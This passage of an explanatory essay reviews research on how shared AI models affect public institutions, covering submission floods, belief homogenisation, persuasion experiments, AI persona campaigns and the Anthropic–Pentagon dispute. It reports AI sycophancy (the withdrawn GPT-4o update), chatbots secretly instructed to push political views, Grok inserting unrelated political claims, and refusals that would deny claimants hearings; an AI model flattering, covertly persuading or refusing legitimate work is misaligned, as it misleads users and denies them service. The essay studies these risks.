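The filter reduces the pile from 100,000 letters to 5,930, so an office that reads 600 a day needs about ten days instead of 167. But five in six of the remaining letters are synthetic, and officials never see letters from 20 genuine writers. For half of the remaining letters to be genuine, the filter would have to catch 99% of the synthetic ones. Real detectors become less accurate when text has been lightly edited or paraphrased.

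Defining a "genuine" submission is harder. A disabled man with a real claim might ask a chatbot to write his appeal. A filter that rejected synthetic text would exclude the people for whom AI is most useful. It is safer to triage letters by grouping similar ones and deciding which to read first, with officials checking a random sample of those ranked lowest. Even then, a biased system could keep some groups of people waiting without their learning why.

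An agency that wants to know what the public thinks can convene a random citizen panel, selecting people by lot, giving them evidence and asking for their judgment, as Taiwan has done with a citizens' assembly. A campaign cannot flood a panel, because nobody can volunteer for it. But the lottery can miss people with unusual knowledge or an unusually large stake in the decision, and those who can't take time off work may decline a place. Agencies would still need open comments to gather facts and objections, but they could stop treating the number of letters as a measure of public opinion.

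A panel cannot decide whether a particular person qualifies for a benefit. For such claims, the best remedy may be to remove the need to apply. If a government already has records of a parent's income and children's ages, it can pay child benefit without an application. Schmitz and colleagues include such automatic services among the possible responses, but warn that large redesigns can take years and often need new laws. Automatic services would also miss people whose records are wrong or incomplete. Those people would still have to write in, and officials would need time to read their letters.

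## How shared AI models affect public opinion and elections

If most people who write to an official take their arguments from the same chatbot, the official learns little from their letters, even with time to read every one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this narrowing of public debate "belief homogenisation". They also warn of "belief reinforcement", in which assistants that tend to agree with users strengthen their existing views.

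A shared AI model can give people similar arguments while making each of them more certain of their own position. Suppose two residents disagree about closing the town's hospital, and each asks the same chatbot for help with a letter. The chatbot gives each of them a tidy argument about costs and travel times and assures them that their position is reasonable. Both become more certain, but neither learns that the next-nearest hospital has no maternity ward, which a neighbour might have mentioned.

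### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed why a group can judge better than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. Adding up the probabilities of exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101 gives

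Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

where k is the number of correct votes and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. The majority is right about 98% of the time because the voters' mistakes rarely all point the same way.

Now suppose that on half of all questions everyone follows one source, which is also right 60% of the time. On those questions, 101 votes are worth no more than one:

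0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79

The majority used to be wrong on one question in 50 and is now wrong on about one in five, although each voter is as accurate as before.

A more accurate source only partly solves the problem. If it is right 90% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but the majority's accuracy still falls from 98% to 94%. Employers who share an accurate hiring model face a similar trade-off.

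The majority becomes less accurate even if only some voters follow the source. Suppose 20 of the 101 voters follow it on every question, and it is right 60% of the time. When it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 81 voters must be right to outvote the 20, which happens about one time in three. The majority's overall accuracy drops to about 73%.

These figures exaggerate what AI could do, because real voters were never independent. They read the same newspapers and talk to the same friends. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* accepts this but argues that chatbots are a more pervasive influence, since people use them for work, personal decisions and casual conversation. Chatbot conversations are also private, so nobody else sees a false answer and can correct it publicly, as a rival newspaper can with a false story.

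The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether closing the hospital would save money. It does not apply to whether the saving would justify longer journeys, though people still need to hear the arguments on each side. In practice, the important quantity is how much correlation AI adds to what was already there. Researchers have measured this for writing but not for votes.

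### Similar essays and slanted suggestions

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to write 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. Each writer worked in three ways: alone, with suggestions from GPT-3, and with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The researchers reduced each essay to its key points and scored how similar these were, from 0 to 1, to the key points of other essays on the same topic.

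Essays written alone scored 0.154 for similarity to one another, and those written with InstructGPT scored 0.166, a small but statistically significant increase. By one measure, 88% of the key points in the InstructGPT essays were unique, compared with 94% in essays written alone. GPT-3 had no significant effect, although writers accepted its suggestions as often as InstructGPT's. This suggests that training models on human feedback, which makes them more helpful, also makes their output more uniform.

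The sentences that people typed themselves were as varied as usual, so the essays were more alike because of the suggestions people accepted, which made up about a third of each essay. The experiment used models that are now several years old. It also didn't measure beliefs, and a writer who accepts a stock argument in an essay may still think independently.

A slanted assistant can affect beliefs too. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI help. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media.

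People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the others to argue for its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, because even people who spent four to six minutes writing their five sentences leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed.

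Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant and a topic on which few people have firm views, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have less effect. But ordinary chatbots have a much larger audience, and they can be slanted without anyone intending it.

Research into older media found that news changes which issues people think about, and what they see as the problem, more than it changes their minds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw on this research and do not expect AI to convert everyone to one ideology. A chatbot that always treats a hospital closure as a question of cost could change what people see as the problem without persuading anyone to support the closure. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also consider the objection that companies will want models with original ideas, because research depends on them. They reply that government offices, law firms and banks usually prefer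 safe, consistent wording, so competition may do little to make AI-generated text more varied.

### Agreement as false evidence

Suppose someone is 60% sure that the closure would save money. She asks five well-informed people, each of whom is right 60% of the time and reaches a view independently. If all five agree with her, she can reasonably be about 92% sure. If she instead asks a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user seems to believe, she should still be 60% sure after five replies. But she may mistake those replies for five independent opinions. Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* lists it among the obstacles to good public debate.

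Sycophancy is excessive agreement by a chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when a user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for their actions. These findings concern private conduct and do not show how sycophancy affects political views.

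The best political evidence comes from three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first said, for example, how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect.

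People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased. A company that follows its users' ratings would therefore tend to choose the agreeable kind, which hardens users' views. One-sided facts caused the shift in attitudes, while people's enjoyment came from the validation, so a friendly assistant that gives both sides of the evidence might keep its users without making them more extreme.

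### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A company can unintentionally make a model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Developers train models with reward signals, which score some answers higher than others. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

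OpenAI released the update after its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback when it updated the model. The case is good evidence that ratings can push a model towards flattery. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so one training mistake could reach more people than any newspaper. OpenAI restored the earlier version within about a week, which shows that a developer can reverse an obvious failure quickly, but a milder tendency that nobody complained about could last much longer.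 Nobody seems to have measured whether the update changed anyone's politics.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set three conditions for reinforcement to become a society-wide problem. Assistants must replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory and personalisation must be common, and companies must gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. The first condition is the most doubtful. The researchers themselves say that fears about social media "filter bubbles" were overstated, and that people's face-to-face circles are more politically uniform than what they see online. Someone who talks to a mildly agreeable chatbot instead of like-minded friends might hear more disagreement than before.

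### How well chatbots persuade

An agreeable chatbot strengthens the view a user already has, but researchers have also tested chatbots that try to change it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and politics. The topics ranged from ones people had weak opinions about to ones they had strong opinions about.

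When GPT-4 had personal details about participants, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81% higher than with human opponents. Excluding ties, this means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human in about 64% of comparisons, not that it persuaded 81% more people.

The 81% is a gain over human debaters, but both 2026 drafts of the position paper describe it as a gain over AI or arguments without personalisation. The earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported that GPT-4 without personal details also outperformed humans by 21%, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of personalisation than the position paper suggests.

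A much larger study found that personalisation matters little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without personalisation, the models moved opinion by about 8.5 points, and giving them information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

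A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Of the instructions given to the model, the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so the most persuasive chatbots may leave people worse informed.

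By 2026, AI could persuade people better than expert debaters could in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

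Volume and speed seem to explain the gap. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, with the median participant writing 68 words and the chatbot 614. All four models in that experiment did better than human persuasion on immigration.

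### Trials that reduced false belief and division

AI's ability to give someone many relevant facts also helps correct mistaken beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, describes one of the early experiments, in which three exchanges with GPT-4 Turbo had a large and lasting effect. Other attempts to change such beliefs mostly fail. The GPT-4 Turbo experiment did not compare AI with people, however, so a patient, well-informed person might have done just as well.

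AI can also mediate political disagreements. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trials in which small groups of British people discussed divisive issues such as Brexit and immigration. A language model used each group's opinions to draft statements that its members might accept. Participants preferred the model's drafts to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

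Another promising use of AI is correcting people's mistaken beliefs about their political opponents. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites research showing that partisans overestimate how extreme the other side is, and that correcting this error increases support for democratic norms.

These trials show that chatbots do not inevitably harden opinion. But participants did not choose their chatbots, and researchers set the instructions. Rathje and colleagues found that people who can choose a chatbot tend to prefer ones that agree with them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

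### An eight-week test in ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Most people rarely have such conversations. A company could instead slip political arguments into conversations about something else. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok did this clumsily, bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments.

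Velez and colleagues tested a subtler version. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

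The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the secret arguments about 1%, which could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people whose chatbot argued its assigned side at least once. A passing remark also persuades less than a sustained argument, and the sentences on basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

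Participants with the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it after the study, although they had used it just as much during the eight weeks. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would probably lose customers.

This is the strongest evidence against the fear that a company could secretly turn its users against their own opinions. It is less relevant to homogenisation and reinforcement, because a chatbot doesn't have to change the subject to give its usual arguments to everyone who asks about the hospital, and users put up little resistance to a chatbot that agrees with them.

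In a smaller test before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be positive about social media in some of the conversations. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the secret arguments on basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant therefore matters more when people raise the subject themselves or have a task that requires it, such as writing a letter with the chatbot's help.

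### Elections in 2025 and 2026

In experiments reported in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues also found that conversations with a chatbot arguing for one candidate shifted voters' preferences during the campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. But the researchers arranged the conversations, so the results do not show how many votes chatbots changed in those elections.

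Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study the media, argued in their 2025 essay *Don't Panic (Yet)* that fears about AI's effect on elections went beyond the evidence. Persuading large numbers of people is difficult, and voters already see more political content than they can pay attention to, so producing more of it changes little. An older review of 49 field experiments supports them, finding that canvassing, phone calls and other campaign contact had minimal effects on whom Americans voted for in general elections.

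Data from the 2026 US midterms also suggest limited exposure. In the last week of September, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. People who discuss politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

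These percentages describe conversations, though, not voters. Someone who has 200 conversations and asks about the election in one of them contributes only 0.5%, but she has still consulted a chatbot about her vote. An invented example shows how the effects could add up. Suppose 5% of voters have one persuasive conversation about a ballot measure, support among them rises by 21 points, and 40% of the effect lasts until polling day. Support across the electorate then rises by

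0.05 × 21 × 0.4 = 0.42 percentage points

That would matter only in a very close vote. The effect on a choice between well-known candidates would probably be smaller, because the 21 points come from an issue on which few Americans have firm views. The calculation also assumes that every conversation pushes voters in the same direction. If half the conversations favoured each side, the effects would roughly cancel, as independent mistakes do in Condorcet's theorem. One popular model with a consistent slant is therefore more dangerous for elections than several equally persuasive models whose slants differ.

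Another reply to the sceptics is that AI can influence voters who never open a chatbot. In *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned about coordinated groups of AI personas. One operator could run thousands of accounts, each with its own name, history and writing style. The accounts would join online communities and make a fringe opinion look popular. Unlike older bots, they could hold long conversations and adapt to what people said. Hackenburg and colleagues write that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters.

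The personas would exploit correlation neglect, the tendency to treat related opinions as if they were independent. A reader who sees 50 strangers agree may reasonably change her mind, but if one operator controls all 50, she has heard only one opinion. This could work even if no single message is persuasive, so experiments on individual conversations cannot rule it out. The warning is still mostly a forecast, and Simon and Altay's point about attention applies here too, because personas can influence only people who read their posts.

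Personas would also be harder to detect than a slanted chatbot. Velez and colleagues point out that a company cannot completely hide political persuasion by a chatbot, because it must appear in the chatbot's replies. An outside auditor can ask the same questions every week and see whether the answers change. To detect personas, the auditor would first have to work out which accounts belong together, and most of the data needed to do that is available only to the platforms.

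## Why safe models may not be enough to protect institutions

An auditor who questions a chatbot every week can find out whether its answers are slanted. She cannot learn from those answers how many people are using it to write appeals, or how long the courts will take to read them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues build their case against relying on model-level safeguards on this gap. The case has two premises and a conclusion:

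1. Model-level safeguards judge one output, or one user, at a time.
2. Some damage to institutions comes only from many acceptable outputs together.
3. So a model can pass every such check while people's use of it damages an institution.

This argument shows only that a clean safety record does not prove that institutions are safe. Safeguards might still help a good deal. The February preprint, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, makes the stronger claim that safeguards cannot adequately mitigate these risks. That claim requires the further premise that no such safeguard could prevent much of the damage. The March draft does not need this premise because it grants that safeguards help in part.

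### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for refusals and most filters, which respond to individual requests, but not for every test a developer can run. A developer can ask a model the same question 1,000 times and count how many different arguments it gives, or ask once as a conservative and once as a socialist and see whether the model agrees with both. These tests compare answers to find patterns, and they need no data about society. A developer can therefore detect a tendency towards uniform or flattering answers, although the effect on public opinion also depends on how many people use the model and what else they read.

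Congested courts are the best support for the second premise. An extra claim does some harm by delaying everyone behind it, but it is acceptable because the claimant is entitled to a hearing. A chatbot that refused to help her might deprive her of that hearing to spare other people a delay they would never notice.

Other examples fit less well. The fake Biden robocall was unacceptable on its own. So is every post by an AI persona, because it deceives readers about who is speaking.

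Floods of submissions often include both acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters a day but can read only 600, and 50 of the 1,000 impersonate someone. If a model refused to write every impersonation, the backlog would grow by 350 letters a day instead of 400. This would help, since fake letters mislead officials as well as delaying them, but the office would still fall behind.

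### Phishing emails and missing context

The idea that safety depends on more than the model is older than the position paper. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of a phishing email, which might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The text is that of an ordinary office email, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model does not receive. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

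Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories, then add the misleading context himself. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be placed where attackers use the output, as email scanners and lists of malicious links are.

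Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the user intends. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply by Cullen O'Keefe, argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is compatible with this, because they argue for a weaker claim than the one in their title.

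The essay is mainly about misuse, and its argument differs from the position paper's. Giving models more information about their users might reduce phishing without shortening any court's queue. A model with access to the malicious attachment would have reason to refuse, but even complete information about a benefits claimant would give it no reason to refuse her, because the relevant fact is how many other claims the court has received that month.

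### Sound banks in an unsound system

Banking is a closer precedent for harm that appears only in the aggregate. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues, 2009) blamed the financial crisis partly on regulators who assumed that making each bank safe would make the whole system safe. It called this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. A prudent bank sells an asset that has become riskier, but if many banks sell at once, the price collapses and all of them have to sell more.

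This can happen even when every bank follows a sensible rule. Suppose each bank has assets of €100 million and debts of €90 million, which leaves €10 million of capital, and its rule is to hold assets worth no more than ten times its capital. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth €99 million and its capital is €9 million, so it must sell €9 million of assets. One small bank can do that without affecting the market. But if every bank does it and the sales push prices down by another 1%, each bank must sell about €8 million more.

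Brunnermeier and colleagues distinguish microprudential regulation, which protects individual financial institutions, from macroprudential regulation, which protects the financial system as a whole. They want capital requirements to rise when lending and borrowing across the system grow unusually fast, even if each bank looks healthy. A similar rule for public bodies would respond to an institution's total workload, regardless of the quality of any one submission. For example, a court could automatically get temporary judges whenever the average wait passed six months.

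They also point out that highly regulated banks were central to the crisis, so applying the existing rules to more firms would not have addressed the cause. Similarly, stricter tests of individual outputs would not help a court that receives too many valid claims.

The banking analogy has limits. The prudent act itself causes the damage in banking, whereas a model's good behaviour does not cause the delay in the courts. Public debate is a closer match, because training that makes each answer safer can also make answers more alike. Regulators could also inspect banks' accounts, while nobody collects comparable figures on how people use AI across all providers. And some banks were not sound before the 2008 crisis. Northern Rock, a British lender that failed, might have survived with the same assets if it had borrowed for longer periods. The crisis is good evidence that safe parts can make an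 unsafe system, but not that the checks on individual banks were good enough.

### Three relations to alignment

The March draft divides its seven failure modes by how alignment affects them.

| Effect of alignment | Failure modes | What better alignment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the risk untouched | Congested bureaucracy, epistemic flood, power concentration | Little, because cost and scale drive these problems |
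| Makes the risk worse | Belief homogenisation, belief reinforcement, normative centralisation | Reduce the risk in part, at some cost to other aims |
| Could reduce the risk | Unauditable authority | Make a model's stated reasons more reliable and its decisions less biased |

Even a perfectly aligned model makes appeals easy to write and lets a government replace staff whose cooperation it used to need. Alignment does reduce the epistemic flood somewhat, because a model that refuses to imitate politicians keeps out some of the worst material, but someone must still check the rest.

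Homogenisation is the clearest case of alignment making a risk worse. Training on human feedback rewards answers that raters find helpful and uncontroversial, which may explain why Padmakumar and He found more uniform essays only with the model trained this way. A newer technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains models on problems whose answers a computer can check. According to research that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, this technique makes a model's reasoning more consistent but leaves it with fewer ways to reach a valid answer.

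Developers could reward variety instead, but a model with more varied answers is harder to keep consistent and safe. Some uniformity is also useful, since everyone who asks about an appeal deadline should get the same date.

Belief reinforcement doesn't fit this classification well. The draft lists it among the problems that alignment methods cause, but also says that less sycophantic training would reduce it. Whether better alignment would reduce it depends on what a model should be aligned with. Training on users' ratings aligns a model with what people enjoy hearing, which may not be what they would want on reflection. OpenAI treated GPT-4o's flattery as a fault, so belief reinforcement arguably belongs with the risks that better alignment could reduce.

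Such improvements could solve at most part of the problem of unauditable authority. If a model's written reasons reliably matched the process behind its answer, an official could check its decision to refuse a benefit much as she checks a colleague's work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between reasons and process comes from how these models are built, in which case more training may not remove it. Better explanations would also leave the problems of scale and secrecy unsolved.

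### How a developer's values reach a government

Normative centralisation can occur even when alignment works as the developer intended. The developer first writes a document describing how its model should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. Employees write most of these documents, with some outside consultation, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The company also decides who will rate the model's answers, what guidelines they will follow and how to resolve their disagreements. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) includes these among the organisational decisions that determine which values a model reproduces.

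Training then builds those values into the model, and a government that buys the model gets them by default. The government can change some of them with its own instructions or further training, but only if it has the staff to do so and realises there is something to change.

Suppose a health ministry asks a model how to distribute a scarce drug, and the model ranks the options by years of life saved. Another ethical tradition would put the sickest patients first. An official reading the model's clear memo may not notice that it settles a moral question her parliament has never debated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast this with SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows that someone is putting pressure on it, but it may not notice that it has imported a developer's values.

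In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department publicly disputed such limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since November 2024. According to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, the department demanded in a memo of 9 January 2026 that all AI contracts allow "any lawful use" and that models be free from the restrictions in companies' usage policies. Anthropic insisted on two limits, no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

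The designation is normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, defended it by pointing to Claude's constitution. He said Claude had a different "policy preference" built into it and could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*.

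The courts have so far reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settled who should choose the values of a model that the state uses.

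The dispute is only partly an example of imported values. An earlier decision in the case, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, describes three layers of protection in the public version of Claude: alignment training, safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy that customers accept. The department's memo was about usage policies, which any buyer can read before signing, while Michael complained about values inside the model, which are much harder to inspect. The case shows that a developer and a government can disagree about values, but it is weak evidence that values enter unnoticed, because this government noticed and objected.

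The department also had alternatives. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). By June the department was about two-thirds of the way through moving off Anthropic's systems, Michael said in remarks reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A ministry in a small country, with a handful of programmers and no influence over suppliers, would find switching far harder.

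People can reasonably disagree about which side better served self-government. A limit on mass surveillance protects citizens' freedom to criticise the state, but an unelected company set it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that, whichever side one prefers, such decisions are being made outside established democratic processes. That criticism applies to a department's memo as well as a company's policy, and a public debate in Congress would address it better than either.

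Another option is to let the public write the rules. The March draft cites research in which representative samples of citizens drafted constitutions for AI models. The resulting models did about as well on safety tests as models with developer-written rules, and showed less bias. Each country could adopt its own constitution, although a model that faithfully followed the majority there might treat minorities worse.

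### What AI companies can see and limit

The first premise is true of many safeguards, but the strongest objection to it is that a company can also look for patterns across conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the provider of a closed model can review a whole account, which may contain hundreds of queries, and that this is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. A provider can also count requests across accounts. Anthropic has published the share of American conversations with Claude that concern elections, so it could presumably notice if requests for help with appeals to one court tripled in a month.

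It is harder to say what the provider should do next. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 claims a month and receives 1,100, including 300 written with chatbots. One provider's users wrote half of those, or 150. To bring the total down to 1,000 by itself, that provider would have to turn away 100 of its 150 claimants, most or all of whom might have a good case. If all 100 then used a rival chatbot, the court would still receive 1,100 claims.

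A volume limit works better against one person who sends 500 objections to a housing development, because most users would never reach it. When many people each file their own claim, the provider could do more good by warning the court early with anonymous totals, so that the court could find more staff.

However, a company may know least about some of a government's most sensitive uses of its model. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back-door access to its technology once it is deployed in a national security system.

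### Power, human agency and manipulation in company policies

Developers can also train models to consider effects on society. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone seize illegitimate power. Such attempts have usually needed the cooperation of many people, and a model that did their work would remove the check created by their ability to refuse. Anthropic also encourages Claude to look beyond the individual user by imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response for all of them. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

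These rules should work best when a request makes its purpose clear, such as one for a plan to track a government's critics. They are less useful for a request to help with an appeal against a benefits decision. Even if Claude imagines a million people asking for help with such an appeal, the best policy is probably still to help, because most will have an honest reason to ask.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that company policies provide security, not safety. Singhal defines security as enforcing a boundary that a system's owner has drawn, and safety as keeping risk to a level that society is willing to tolerate. Safety therefore depends on everyone who uses the system. For example, locking a gun in a safe makes the gun secure, but a society's safety from guns comes from its laws, training and norms.

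Singhal also warns that an ambiguous clause in a model's constitution can affect every copy of the model at once, whereas people in an office may catch each other's mistakes. This is a good reason for outsiders to scrutinize these constitutions. Singhal accepts that they are still useful, since restricting what a model can do may still lower the risk in the real world.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Most thresholds concern biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An election authority cannot rely on these voluntary frameworks to guard against manipulation, because companies have treated it inconsistently. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework, leaving it to the Model Spec and to rules on how customers may use its products. That September,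 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

A threshold for manipulation would also miss part of the danger, because it is based on how persuasive a model is, not how many people use it. A model that shifts opinion by ten points among 1% of voters changes the overall result by 0.1 points. A model that shifts opinion by one point among half of voters changes it by 0.5 points, but might never reach the threshold.

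### Open-weight models and competing providers

These company measures depend on users staying with a company that applies them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Someone who runs it on their own computers can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. A campaign that wanted to write 100,000 different comments would have an obvious reason to use such a model.

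Open-weight models are also the best protection against imported values, because a government can adapt one to its own laws and keep it if the developer changes its policy. One capable country could do this for a region that shares its language. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see three limits to this approach. The chips still come from a few suppliers, commercial providers offer support and guarantees that make them easier to choose, and someone must still decide which values to build in. Restricting open-weight models would make some floods easier to control but would leave governments more dependent on the largest companies.

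Competition between closed providers creates a similar conflict. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies tend to underinvest in preventing harm to people who are not their customers. Faulty brakes, for example, endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. A chatbot's customer is the claimant, not the court, so a provider that refused to help claimants would lose business to protect an institution that pays it nothing.

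Askell and colleagues think companies are more likely to act responsibly together if they trust one another and gain little by not cooperating. Providers could plausibly agree to share warnings about overloaded public services, which would require little of them. They would find it much harder to agree to turn away customers, especially when those customers could download an open-weight model instead.

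### Decision records, several suppliers and simulations

Measures outside the model do not depend on which model people use. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to keep a record of each official decision that an AI system makes or supports. The record would include the information the system received, the model version, its instructions, the sources it consulted and how uncertain it was. Auditors should be able to search these records across cases.

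In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, searchable records would have let an auditor compare the risk scores of Dutch and non-Dutch parents in an afternoon. But a record of a decision's inputs does not fully explain the decision, and records don't help the public if officials can keep them secret. Records also don't reduce the number of claims that arrive.

A government could also buy from several suppliers. Suppose two models assess the same benefit claims, each is wrong in 5% of cases, and an official reviews every case on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only

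0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

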